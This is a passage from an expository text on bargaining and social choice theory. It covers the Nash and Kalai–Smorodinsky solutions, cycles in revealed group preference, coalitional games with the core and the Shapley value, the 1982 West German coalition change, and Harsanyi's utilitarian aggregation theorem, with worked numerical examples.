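Suppose a regulation forbids Hal from taking more than half. The equal split is still allowed and still has the highest product, so the Nash solution does not change. But Hal's maximum is now 1/2, while Gina's is still 1. For both to get the same fraction of their maximum, Gina must get twice as much as Hal.

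| Situation | Gina's maximum | Hal's maximum | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Hal capped at 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |

The cap removes only divisions that neither rule would have chosen, yet under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule it reduces Hal's share by a third. The pair chose (1/2, 1/2) without the cap and (2/3, 1/3) with it, although both divisions were available each time. These choices form a cycle in which each division is revealed preferred to the other, so no single ranking of the two predicts both choices.

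### When a group relation exists

Nash's independence condition rules out this kind of reversal. Peters and Wakker (1991) proved in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences* that a bargaining rule meets this condition if and only if it always picks the best outcome according to some binary relation, meaning a fixed set of pairwise comparisons.

Suppose first that the rule always picks the outcome that stands above all the others in some relation. If it picks x from a set and we remove other outcomes, x still stands above those that remain, so the rule still picks x, as Nash's condition requires.

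Conversely, suppose that Nash's condition holds, and use revealed preference as the relation. Let x be the rule's choice from a set S. Then x is revealed preferred to everything else in S, and we must check that nothing else in S is revealed preferred to x. Suppose that some y in S is revealed preferred to x. Then the rule picks y from some set T that also contains x. Both x and y belong to the overlap of S and T. By Nash's condition, the rule must still pick x when we shrink S to the overlap, and must still pick y when we shrink T to it. But the rule picks only one outcome from each set, so x and y are the same outcome.

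Peters and Wakker point out that the theorem depends on two features of their framework. The rule never returns a tie, and whenever it covers two feasible sets, it also covers their overlap.

A relation of this kind can still contain a cycle. Suppose three members use the following rule. If they can all get more than 1, they maximise the product of their gains above 1. If they can't all get at least 1, they maximise the product of their utilities. In the remaining cases, they can all get at least 1, but one member gets exactly 1 whenever they do. If that is member 1, they favour member 3. If it is member 2, they favour member 1, and if it is member 3, they favour member 2.

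| Choice between | Member stuck at 1 | Member favoured | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 1 | (2, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) | 1 | 3 | (1, 1, 2) |
| (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 | (1, 2, 1) |

This is a cycle of length three, yet the rule is efficient and meets Nash's condition. The cycle does not violate the condition because the group never has to choose from these three outcomes alone. If all three are available, so is a lottery that gives every member 4/3, and the rule picks the lottery.

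Peters and Wakker show that, in a group of two members, efficiency and Nash's condition exclude cycles of length three but not of length four. Their example starts from a transitive ranking that puts (8, 4) above (1, 9), (1, 9) above (9, 1), and (9, 1) above (4, 8). They then reverse only the comparison between (8, 4) and (4, 8), so that (4, 8) beats (8, 4) and the four outcomes form a cycle. The resulting rule still meets both conditions.

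For two members, the missing condition is continuity, which requires that small changes in the feasible set produce only small changes in the choice. With three or more members, cycles can occur even when the choice is continuous. Forbidding all cycles up to some fixed length is not enough, because longer ones can remain. The group has to satisfy the *strong axiom of revealed preference*, which forbids cycles of every length.

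| Conditions on an efficient rule | Two members | Three or more members |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's independence condition | Cycles of length four possible | Cycles of length three possible |
| Nash's condition and continuity | A group utility function exists | Cycles still possible |
| Strong axiom and continuity | A group utility function exists | A group utility function exists |

Continuity matters even when a group's choices contain no cycles. Suppose Gina and Hal always give Gina as much as possible and consider Hal only to break ties. Their choices fit a transitive ranking, but there is no way to assign numbers to the outcomes so that higher-ranked outcomes always get higher numbers.

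The Nash solution passes all these tests for any number of members. When the disagreement point is zero, the group's utility function is the product of its members' utilities, though ranking lotteries by this product violates the independence axiom. An observer still can never tell from the group's choices whether it prefers (1, 2) or (2, 1), because whenever both are feasible, so is (1.5, 1.5), which has a higher product than either.

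### Changing the default

These results hold the disagreement point fixed. Suppose someone promises Gina 0.4 if she and Hal fail to agree. They can still divide one unit in any way they like, so the feasible set is unchanged, but the Nash product is now (x₁ − 0.4) × x₂. The equal split scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the maximum. In general, each member gets her default plus half of what is left, so Gina's share is

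d₁ + (1 − d₁ − d₂)/2.

Every 0.1 added to Gina's default moves 0.05 from Hal to her. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also moves to (0.7, 0.3), because Gina and Hal can now each gain at most 0.6.

From the same feasible set, the pair chose (0.5, 0.5) before the promise and (0.7, 0.3) after it. Anyone who saw only the available options and the pair's choices would find the same two-step reversal as in the case of the cap, this time under Nash's own rule. The promise never has to be carried out. Similarly, suppose that last year's spending continues whenever the parties in a parliament fail to pass a budget. If a court replaces that default with an automatic 10% cut, the bargain will shift towards the parties that mind the cut least, even if every party dislikes both defaults. Whoever sets the default can change the group's direction without changing any member's preferences. In larger groups,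 some members may be able to do this themselves by threatening to act without the rest.

Most theorists think it reasonable for a bargain to depend on what each member would get without a deal, since a member with a good alternative needs the deal less. *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution* (Lahiri, 1988) requires that a member get more if their no-deal outcome improves while the others' stay the same.

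Sometimes there is no obvious default. In *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, Vartiainen (2007) imagines two roommates who share the only available apartment in town and are negotiating over cleaning, music and guests. If they fail to agree, they will still live together, but nobody can say how. A similar gap arises in arbitration, where he notes that theorists typically don't explain why the default they assume would come about.

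Vartiainen lets the rule choose both an agreement s and a reference outcome r to maximise (s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂). He proves that, for two people, only this method meets suitably extended versions of Nash's conditions. If the roommates' possible payoffs are the divisions of one unit, including wasteful ones, the method picks (0.5, 0.5) as the agreement and (0, 0) as the reference. If their life together could also go badly enough to give them (−0.4, 0), the reference moves to that outcome and the agreement moves to (0.3, 0.7), so the roommate with more to lose gets less. The method is consistent about pairs of agreements and references, but the agreement it chooses still depends on an outcome that both roommates want to avoid.

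Vartiainen cites a result by Conley, McLean and Wilkie that no social choice rule can satisfy the standard bargaining conditions without a reference outcome. The reference outcome gives the members' utilities a common starting point, which a list of rankings lacks.

### Is Nash's condition a demand of reason?

Nash defended his condition as a matter of commitment. If two people would settle on x when they can choose anything in T, they should also be willing to promise not to pursue anything outside a smaller set S that contains x. This promise restricts them less than settling on x does, and once they have made it, they can choose only from S. Peters and Wakker add that, in S, the two people need to agree only that x is better than a shorter list of alternatives. They suggest that Nash may have been relying on a more basic idea, that the two people can be treated as a single decision-maker.

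If a group already ranks outcomes in a fixed order, removing options it wouldn't choose can't change its choice. Nash's condition requires the same of a bargain. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, concedes that criticism of the condition loses its force when a welfare function is given from outside. But people who are still bargaining have no such function yet. Whether they should act as if they did is in dispute, so the condition would be a poor argument for treating them that way.

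A more practical argument for the condition is that it removes the incentive to spend money on adding or removing options that nobody expects to use. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Gina should be willing to pay up to 1/6 of a unit for the regulation that caps Hal's share, and Hal should be willing to pay as much to stop it, even though neither expects to use the options it rules out. Under Nash's rule, neither has a reason to pay for this, though both still have good reason to fight over the default.

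On the other side, the economist William Thomson asks, if the removed options all favoured a particular member, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" Hal could once hope for everything, and now he can hope for half at most. If bargaining power depends on what people could get, his has fallen. Nash's rule already lets one unchosen outcome, the disagreement point, affect the bargain, so it is not obvious why a member's best outcome should have no influence. One possible answer is that disagreement will happen if talks break down, whereas the two members can't both get their best outcomes.

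Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence condition with *monotonicity*. Roughly, suppose the options improve so that, for any given payoff to Gina, Hal can get at least as much as before, while Gina's maximum stays the same. Then Hal should not end up with less. Nash's rule violates this condition. Suppose Gina and Hal can choose any of three plans, or a lottery over them. The first is worth 1 to Gina and 0 to Hal, the second is worth 0 to Gina and 1 to Hal, and the third is a compromise worth 0.75 to each. The Nash solution is the compromise.

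If a plan worth 1 to Gina and 0.7 to Hal replaces the compromise, Hal can get at least as much as before at every level of Gina's payoff. When she gets 0.75, for example, a lottery can now give him 0.775. But the Nash solution moves to the new plan, which lowers Hal's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.77, 0.77), so both gain.

Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both satisfy efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Nash's is the only such rule that also satisfies independence, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that also satisfies monotonicity. No rule for two people can therefore have all five properties, and reasonable people could give up either independence or monotonicity.

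### What the menu can mean

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, makes a more general objection. He argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking at the objectives, values or norms behind them. In one of his examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were two. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which violates Nash's condition. But the choices make sense if the guest wants an apple and thinks it rude to take the last one.

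A menu can also carry information. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner who orders chicken when the choice is steak or chicken, but orders steak when the menu also lists frogs' legs. He doesn't want frogs' legs, but seeing them on the menu suggests to him that the kitchen can be trusted with a steak.

Gina and Hal could defend their choices in the same way. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they follow one norm, that each should get the same fraction of the most they could have had. We could restore a consistent ranking by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "half, when Hal could have had everything" and "half, when Hal could have had only half" count as different outcomes. But unlimited redescription would make any behaviour consistent, including that of the parliament that cancels its bridge and approves it again. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still makes definite predictions,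 because its formula is fixed in advance. To use it, though, an observer has to know each member's maximum in every new situation, not just which payoffs the pair chose last time.

Even people who accept Nash's condition may disagree about how to apply it. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff recalls negotiating with a partner 2,000 times the size of his company over how to split a $5 million saving. The partner asked for 80%, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to benefit equally. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the partner could easily give up 80%. The partner was comparing gains relative to no deal, while Nalebuff's side was comparing sacrifices relative to an ideal deal.

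He shows that Nash's conditions give different answers under the two framings. Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, while Abe has no use for more than two-thirds. When the conditions are applied to gains, the two would get half each if Abe also wanted the whole serving, because they would be in the same position. Abe's smaller appetite only removes options, and half each is still possible, so by the independence condition they still get half each.

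To apply them to sacrifices, start from the ideal of a full serving for Bea and two-thirds for Abe. These add up to 5/3 of a serving, so the two must give up 2/3 between them. Nalebuff adds options with larger sacrifices for Abe, which makes their positions symmetrical, so each should give up 1/3. By the independence condition, this remains the answer when we remove the extra options.

| Method | Abe's broccoli | Bea's broccoli |
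|---|---|---|
| Nash's conditions applied to gains | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nash's conditions applied to sacrifices | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/5 | 3/5 |

Both applications of Nash's conditions discard options that nobody would choose, but they give different answers because they start from different imaginary sets of options. Nalebuff therefore restricts the independence condition to sets in which no option gives a member less than the disagreement point or more than that member's ideal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same answer under both framings, since getting 60% of one's ideal means giving up 40% of it.

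The experiments that Nalebuff cites don't settle which framing people prefer. In 1974, Nydegger and Owen had participants divide tokens that were worth more to one than to the other, and the results were closer to equal sacrifices. In one of Roth and Malouf's 1979 games, eight of nine negotiations ended at or near equal gains. We can't infer much from either result about how a firm or a parliament bargains.

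### Weaker conditions

If Nash's condition is too strong, a group might still need to satisfy part of it. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended Kalai and Smorodinsky's approach to larger groups, using a version of independence that applies only to options that don't affect the members' maximum payoffs. Nakamura similarly requires the choice to stay the same only when each member's maximum is the same in the larger and smaller sets. Capping Hal's share at half lowers only his maximum, so the pair may change their choice. If a regulation instead banned some lopsided divisions but still let either of them take everything, they would have to stay with the equal split.

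Nakamura proves that every rule that meets this condition and other standard conditions, such as efficiency and scale invariance, ranks outcomes by a weighted product. To compute it, take the fraction of their maximum that each member receives, raise it to a power that reflects that member's weight, and multiply the results. With Hal's share capped, the equal split gives Gina 1/2 of her maximum and Hal all of his, while a split of 2/3 for Gina and 1/3 for Hal gives each of them 2/3 of their maximum.

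| Outcome | Fractions of maximum | Product of fractions | Smallest fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 2/3 and 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 |

Nash's rule weights members equally, which is equivalent to comparing the products of their fractions, so it ranks the equal split higher. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule scores each outcome using the weights least favorable to it, which put all the weight on the member with the smallest fraction, so it ranks (2/3, 1/3) higher. Intermediate rules allow only a limited range of weights. All of these rules give the group a consistent ranking of fractions, but the same fraction can correspond to a different payoff when a member's maximum changes.

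Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, also lets the group's ranking vary with the feasible set, though in each situation the group must choose as if it had von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. His conditions lead to a rule that sets each member's disagreement utility at 0 and maximum at 1, and then maximises the sum. Without the cap, all complete divisions of Gina and Hal's unit tie with a sum of 1. With the cap, Hal's half counts as 1, and the equal split wins with a sum of 3/2. Removing some of the tied options has broken the tie among the others. The group is rational in each case, but an observer couldn't combine the two cases into one ranking of payoffs.

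Another weakening still ranks outcomes independently of the feasible set but no longer requires the rule to select only one. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) studies rules that may select several outcomes at once. In 1959, Arrow restated Nash's condition for such rules in two parts (this is separate from his independence condition for voting). When the feasible set shrinks, any selected outcome that is still feasible must remain selected. When it grows, the previously selected outcomes must either all remain selected or all drop out.

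Most critics have attacked the requirement about shrinking menus, but Nakada and Nakamura object to the one about growing menus. Suppose a group selects both an equal outcome with low payoffs and an unequal one with a high total, because it can't say which is better. Then a new equal outcome becomes available that gives everyone more than the old equal outcome did. The natural response is to drop the old equal outcome and keep the unequal one alongside the new option. Arrow's version forbids this, because it requires the group to keep both original outcomes or drop both.

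Under the weaker conditions, a group might replace one outcome with another only if everyone gains or the Nash product rises by more than some fixed factor. Suppose Gina and Hal face no cap, get nothing by default, and require an increase of more than 25%. The equal split has a product of 0.25, so they would keep any complete division with a product of at least 0.2, which means any that gives each of them at least about 0.28.

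Nakada and Nakamura prove that, for efficient and continuous rules, Arrow's full condition is equivalent to choosing by a complete and transitive group ranking that behaves continuously. Their weaker conditions guarantee only that strict preference is transitive. The same relaxation led to oligarchies in voting, but in bargaining such a rule can treat all members alike, and the Nash solution is then always among the outcomes it selects. But Gina and Hal are left with a wide range of acceptable divisions, and their ranking places neither 0.3 nor 0.7 for Gina above the other, so the choice may depend on who makes the first proposal.

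## What happens when some members can act without the rest?

If two bargainers fail to agree, each gets the disagreement payoff. In a larger group, some members can also leave together and make their own arrangement. Two of three business partners can set up a rival firm, and two of three parties can form a government. To stay together, the group has to offer its members enough to keep them from leaving.

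Game theorists describe this situation as a *coalitional game*. It consists of a list of members and a number for every possible subgroup, or *coalition*. The number for a coalition S, written v(S), is its *worth*, the amount its members can secure without anyone else's help. In the simplest version, the members can divide that worth among themselves as they like.

Suppose a third person, Ivy, joins Gina and Hal. The three together can make 1, any two can make v, and one person alone makes nothing. Each wants as large a share as possible.

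### The core

A coalition *blocks* an agreement if it could leave and give every one of its members more. The *core* is the set of agreements that no coalition blocks. For an agreement that gives Gina g, Hal h and Ivy i to be in the core, each pair must already be getting at least what it could make alone:

g + h ≥ v

g + i ≥ v

h + i ≥ v

Each person's share appears twice in these lines, so adding them gives 2(g + h + i) ≥ 3v. The three shares add up to 1, so v can be at most 2/3. Conversely, if v is at most 2/3, an equal split gives every pair 2/3, and no pair can do better by leaving. The core therefore exists exactly when v ≤ 2/3.

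At v = 0.6, the equal split is stable, and so is any other division that gives nobody more than 0.4, because any two members then have at least 0.6 between them. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory* point out that at v = 2/3 only the equal split is stable.

At v = 0.8, no way of dividing 1 among the three is stable. The two with the smallest shares always have at most 2/3 between them, so they gain by leaving to share 0.8. The deals can then cycle.

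| Deal | Gina | Hal | Ivy | Who gains from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Gina and Hal leave | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Gina and Hal |
| Ivy wins Hal over | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Hal and Ivy |
| Gina wins Ivy over | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | Gina and Ivy |
| Hal wins Gina over | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Gina and Hal |
| Ivy wins Hal over again | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Hal and Ivy |

Every deal after the equal split wastes 0.2, because a pair makes only 0.8. The three could reunite and all gain, for example by moving from (0.5, 0.3, 0) to (0.55, 0.35, 0.1). But Hal and Ivy would then have 0.45 between them and could make 0.8 by leaving.

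Each of the three people has the same goals at v = 0.6 as at v = 0.8, and the only difference is what a pair can do without the third. But an observer who saw the group only at v = 0.6 might think it valued equality, and one who saw it only at v = 0.8 might think it fickle.

An empty core means only that, for every agreement, some coalition would gain from leaving at once. This doesn't prove that the deals will go round forever, because agents may look further ahead. Hal might turn down Ivy's offer of 0.5 if he expects Gina to win Ivy over next and leave him with nothing. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* explains that this sort of foresight is hard to model because a coalition that leaves may start a long chain of further departures, and it is unclear which chain its members should expect. It also shows that the core stays the same under a limited kind of foresight, in which we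 count only departures to deals that are themselves safe from further departures within the breakaway coalition.

### The general condition

In the 1960s Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found a test for any number of members. Imagine that each member has one unit of time to spread over the coalitions she belongs to. A coalition S that operates for a fraction λ(S) of the time, with all its members present, produces λ(S) × v(S). The schedule is *balanced* if every member's fractions add up to exactly 1. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem is that the core is non-empty if and only if every balanced schedule satisfies

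Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N),

where N is the whole group and the sum runs over the coalitions. No part-time arrangement, in other words, may produce more than everyone working together full time. If Gina, Hal and Ivy each spend half their time with each of the others, the three pairs produce 3 × v/2. This is at most 1 exactly when v is at most 2/3.

A core agreement requires this because it gives the members of each coalition S at least v(S) between them. Multiplying each of these inequalities by λ(S) and adding them up gives each member's share a total weight of 1. The weighted shares therefore sum to v(N), so v(N) must be at least Σ λ(S)v(S). The converse is harder, and Ray proves it with a geometric argument.

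He also derives a simpler test for groups in which a coalition's worth depends only on its size. The core is non-empty exactly when no coalition makes more per head than the whole group does. At v = 0.8, a pair makes 0.4 per head and the whole group only 1/3, so the core is empty. Majority voting over a fixed prize also fails the test. In a committee of five, any three members can take the whole prize, which gives them 1/3 each instead of 1/5, so the earlier majority votes on dividing 100 units of money could continue without ever settling.

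### What a formula settles

The members could try to avoid all this by adopting a formula for dividing whatever they make. The best known is the *Shapley value*. Imagine that the members arrive one at a time, in random order, and that each receives the amount by which her arrival raises the worth of those present. Her Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. In the case of Gina, Hal and Ivy, the first to arrive adds nothing, the second adds v and the third adds 1 − v. Each person is equally likely to arrive in each position, so each gets

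(0 + v + 1 − v)/3 = 1/3,

whatever v is.

The Shapley value always exists and gives a single division of the group's full worth. It is the only division that meets three conditions. Two members who add the same amount to any coalition they join get equal shares. A member who adds exactly what she could make alone to every coalition gets that amount. If the group plays two games at once, each member's share is the sum of her shares in the two games.

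None of this gives anyone a reason to stay, because at v = 0.8 the Shapley value gives each pair a total of 2/3, and any pair can make 0.8 by leaving. Unless something binds the members to the formula, they can reject the division it proposes.

The formula can fail in this way even when the core exists. Suppose Jo has a right glove, Kim and Lee each have a left glove, and a matching pair sells for 1. Jo completes a pair whenever she arrives second or third, so her Shapley value is 2/3, and Kim and Lee get 1/6 each. Jo and Kim then get 5/6 between them, but they could sell a pair for 1 without Lee. The only agreement in the core gives Jo everything, because Kim and Lee can always undercut each other. If two more people with right gloves join, left gloves become scarcer and the core gives everything to Kim and Lee, even though nobody's aims have changed.

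The formula and the incentives agree in one large class of games, called convex games. A game is *convex* if joining a coalition adds at least as much when the coalition is larger. Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the core of such a game always contains the Shapley value, which is the centre of gravity of the core's corners. The game with Gina, Hal and Ivy is convex only if the third arrival adds at least as much as the second, so v can be at most 1/2.

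### Threats as limits

Nash's approach extends easily to three people if only individuals can walk away. They maximise the product of their gains over the disagreement point. It is harder to extend when two of them can also make a deal without the third. We could subtract what members might get in other coalitions before dividing the rest, as Nash subtracts disagreement payoffs. Or we could exclude the agreements that a coalition would block and otherwise ignore its alternatives.

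Suppose Gina and Hal are dividing 1 and get nothing while they argue, but Gina can walk out and take an offer worth 0.4. If we subtract her offer first and split the rest equally, she gets 0.7, as she did when someone promised her 0.4 if the talks failed. If we treat the offer only as a lower limit on her share, she gets 0.5, because she already prefers half to 0.4 and Hal has no reason to believe that she would leave. Under this second treatment, an offer of 0.6 would raise her share only to 0.6. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) cites experiments by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton that support treating such offers as limits. For a single person, the paper allows either treatment, depending on whether she gets the payoff automatically when talks stall or has to walk out to get it.

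For coalitions of two or more, Vohra and Ray (2025) argue in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* that only the limit makes sense. They adapt Nash's conditions and add the *expansion axiom*. Suppose x and y are the only possible agreements, no coalition blocks either one, and the rule selects x, perhaps tied with y. Then there must be some way to enlarge both agreements that keeps x selected. Enlarging them means multiplying each member's payoffs by a factor above 1, the same factor in both agreements, while leaving the coalitions' threats unchanged.

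Without coalitional threats, this follows from Nash's scale invariance. With them, it excludes rules that subtract the threats. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, the possible agreements give three members (3, 3, 1) or (2, 2, 4). The first two members could leave with 6, all of which would go to one of them. A rule might credit each of these two with 1 because of this threat and subtract that 1 from each of their payoffs before multiplying the three members' payoffs together.

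| Agreement | Product after subtraction | Product if all payoffs double |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1) | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 |
| (2, 2, 4) | 1 × 1 × 4 = 4 | 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 |

The agreements tie at first, but doubling the payoffs breaks the tie in favour of (2, 2, 4). Vohra and Ray show that any other factors above 1 do the same. Since (3, 3, 1) never stays tied under such scaling, the rule violates the axiom.

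They prove that a rule meets all the conditions, including equal treatment of members in the same position, if and only if it maximises the Nash product over the agreements that no coalition blocks. They consider the expansion axiom natural and weak, but the theorem depends heavily on it. Someone has a reason to reject the axiom if they think a member should get better terms for having a strong potential partner, even when that member would never leave.

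At v = 0.6 this rule gives Gina, Hal and Ivy equal shares, just as if pairs could make nothing. If a pair can threaten to divide its 0.8 in any way it likes, the rule gives no answer at v = 0.8, because the core is empty. Vohra and Ray therefore require breakaway coalitions to follow the same rule as the whole group. A breakaway pair must then split its 0.8 equally, so it blocks only agreements that give both of its members less than 0.4. The division (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) survives, because every pair includes someone who already has 0.4.

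| Worth of a pair | Core | Shapley value | Vohra and Ray's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | All divisions with no share above 0.4 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| 2/3 | Equal split only | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| 0.8 | Empty | 1/3 each | 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, in any order |

More generally, they prove that the whole group can always reach an efficient agreement of this kind if the group makes at least as much as any two separate coalitions combined. They assume that members can freely transfer payoffs and that each member's bargaining weight is the same in every coalition.

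The agreement is stable only while everyone expects any new pair to share equally. If Ivy, who has 0.2, can credibly offer Hal 0.5 and keep 0.3, both gain and the agreement collapses. The rule also doesn't determine who gets 0.2, although the three members are in identical positions.

### When leaving affects those who stay

So far, a coalition's worth has not depended on what everyone else does. Vohra and Ray drop this assumption in an example about pollution. Each of three countries benefits from the total amount of pollution control but pays only for its own. The countries can sign binding agreements and compensate each other. If they are identical, the payoffs are as follows.

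| Who cooperates | Each cooperating country | Each country acting alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.46 | | 10.39 |
| Two of them | 2.89 | 3.50 | 9.27 |
| None | | 2.67 | 8.00 |

A country that leaves gets 3.50, because the other two do better by continuing to cooperate than by giving up. To keep every country in, the full agreement would have to give each at least 3.50, but its total payoff is too small. Two countries therefore end up cooperating while the third benefits from their efforts, but the model doesn't predict which two.

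The opposite happens in their example of three identical firms forming a cartel. In convenient units, each firm earns 9 if all compete, and the full cartel earns 36, or 12 each. A firm that left would earn 16 if the other two stayed together. But those two would earn only 16 between them, less than the 18 they would earn as separate competitors, so they would split up. The firm that left would then earn 9, less than the 12 it earned in the cartel. If all three firms foresee this, none of them leaves.

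### Whose direction is it?

We can't test a claim that "the group" wants something until we know who belongs to the group. At v = 0.8, each pair pursues as much as it can get for its two members while it lasts. But if "the firm" means whichever pair is currently in business, its choices form a cycle, because the name refers to different people at each step.

West Germany in 1982 is a real case. The Bundestag that voters had elected in 1980 had 497 voting members.

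| Party | Seats |
|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | 226 |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | 218 |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | 53 |

A majority needed 249 votes, so any two of these parties could govern together and none could govern alone. If control of the government is a prize worth 1, this is the game of Gina, Hal and Ivy with v = 1. The core is empty, and the FDP's Shapley value is a third of the prize, although it held only about 11% of the seats.

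The FDP governed with the SPD under Helmut Schmidt until September 1982, when the coalition broke up after a dispute over economic policy. On 1 October, without a new election, the Bundestag voted 256 to 235 to replace Schmidt with the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl, and the FDP joined Kohl's cabinet.

The seat numbers show that the switch was possible, but they don't explain its timing, because the FDP could have given the Christian Democrats a majority at any point since it began governing with the SPD in 1969. The parties cared about policy as well as office. The constitution also made switching harder, because the Bundestag could remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. Unlike in the example with Gina, Hal and Ivy, the available majorities stayed the same in 1982 while the partners' willingness to work together changed.

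Schmidt's programme was the joint programme of the SPD and the FDP, and it lost its majority when the two parties separated. It was not the Bundestag's programme, since largely the same deputies first elected Schmidt and then removed him. West Germany's treaties and debts remained in force under both chancellors, as commitments of the state rather than of either coalition. Anyone who tried in August 1982 to predict the next year's budget from what "the German government" wanted was relying on the aims of a coalition that would break up before it could pass that budget.

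## Can the members' goals be added into one?

A bargain can shift when the default changes, and a coalition can break up when some of its members get a better offer. Members who expect to make many decisions together might try to avoid both problems by writing a single utility function for the group and maximising it from then on. The simplest way is to add up the members' own utility functions. Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that this is also the only way under some fairly mild-looking assumptions.

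### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every member finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, so does the group. If, in addition, some member strictly prefers L, the group strictly prefers L.

The third assumption extends the idea of a Pareto improvement from outcomes to gambles. From these assumptions it follows that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of

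U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions and w₁ to wₙ are fixed positive weights.

The members must also agree on the probabilities. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato has every member rank the same set of lotteries, and each lottery includes the probabilities of its outcomes. Shared probabilities are a reasonable assumption for coin flips but not for next year's sales, so groups whose members have different beliefs need a separate analysis.

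Harsanyi's original version used a weaker third assumption, which required only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are. That version still yields a weighted sum, but some of the weights might be zero or negative, so the group could ignore a member or even work against her goals.

Harsanyi's theorem does not contradict Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow wanted a rule that works for every combination of members' preferences, while Harsanyi takes one combination as given and asks what the group's ranking could look like. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, calls this the "single-profile" theorem. The theorem does not restrict how the weights change when a member's preferences change.

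### Why the group has to add

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little more than coin flips. Suppose Gina and Hal will each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's own scale. An apple has utility 0.6 for Gina, so to her it is exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. A strawberry has utility 0.5 for Hal.

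The group's utility also needs a scale, so let it be 1 when Gina and Hal each get a banana and 0 when each gets a coconut. Suppose it is 0.7 when Gina gets a banana and Hal gets a coconut, and 0.3 for the reverse. The goal of the proof is to find the group's utility when Gina gets an apple and Hal gets a strawberry.

1. If Hal gets a coconut whatever happens, only Gina has anything at stake, so by the third assumption the group shares her preferences. It is therefore indifferent between giving her an apple and giving her a 60% chance of a banana. An apple for Gina and a coconut for Hal must have group utility 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
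2. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Gina and a strawberry for Hal must have group utility 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.
3. Now compare two coin flips. In one, heads gives Gina an apple and Hal a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Gina an apple and Hal a coconut, and tails gives Gina a coconut and Hal a strawberry. Either way, Gina has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Hal has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so the group is too.
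4. The group ranks lotteries by expected utility. If x is its utility for the apple and the strawberry together, then x/2 = (0.42 + 0.15)/2, so x = 0.57.

This is 0.7 times Gina's utility plus 0.3 times Hal's. The same argument with a banana for each person shows that the two weights must add up to 1 on this scale.

The third step rules out any concern for how Gina's luck relates to Hal's. The first coin flip always treats them alike, while the second always gives one of them a coconut and the other something better. A group that disliked unequal results would prefer the first flip. But neither Gina nor Hal has a reason to prefer it, so the group can't prefer it either.

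The proof also assumes free recombination, meaning that any fruit for Gina can go with any fruit for Hal. Harsanyi's own proof relied on this assumption implicitly, as Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. The assumption fails for a couple who must live in the same city. The theorem still holds for them, but the proof is more abstract. By the third assumption, the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's utility, and it must average the group's utility as well. Only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, does this for every mixture. Without free recombination, more than one set of weights may fit. For example, if two partners have identical preferences, every set of positive weights gives the same ranking.

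### What fixes the weights

The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 came from the group's own ranking. If a group already has a ranking that satisfies the assumptions, an observer can work out the weights from how the group would trade one member's best outcome against another's. The theorem doesn't determine which weights a new group should adopt.

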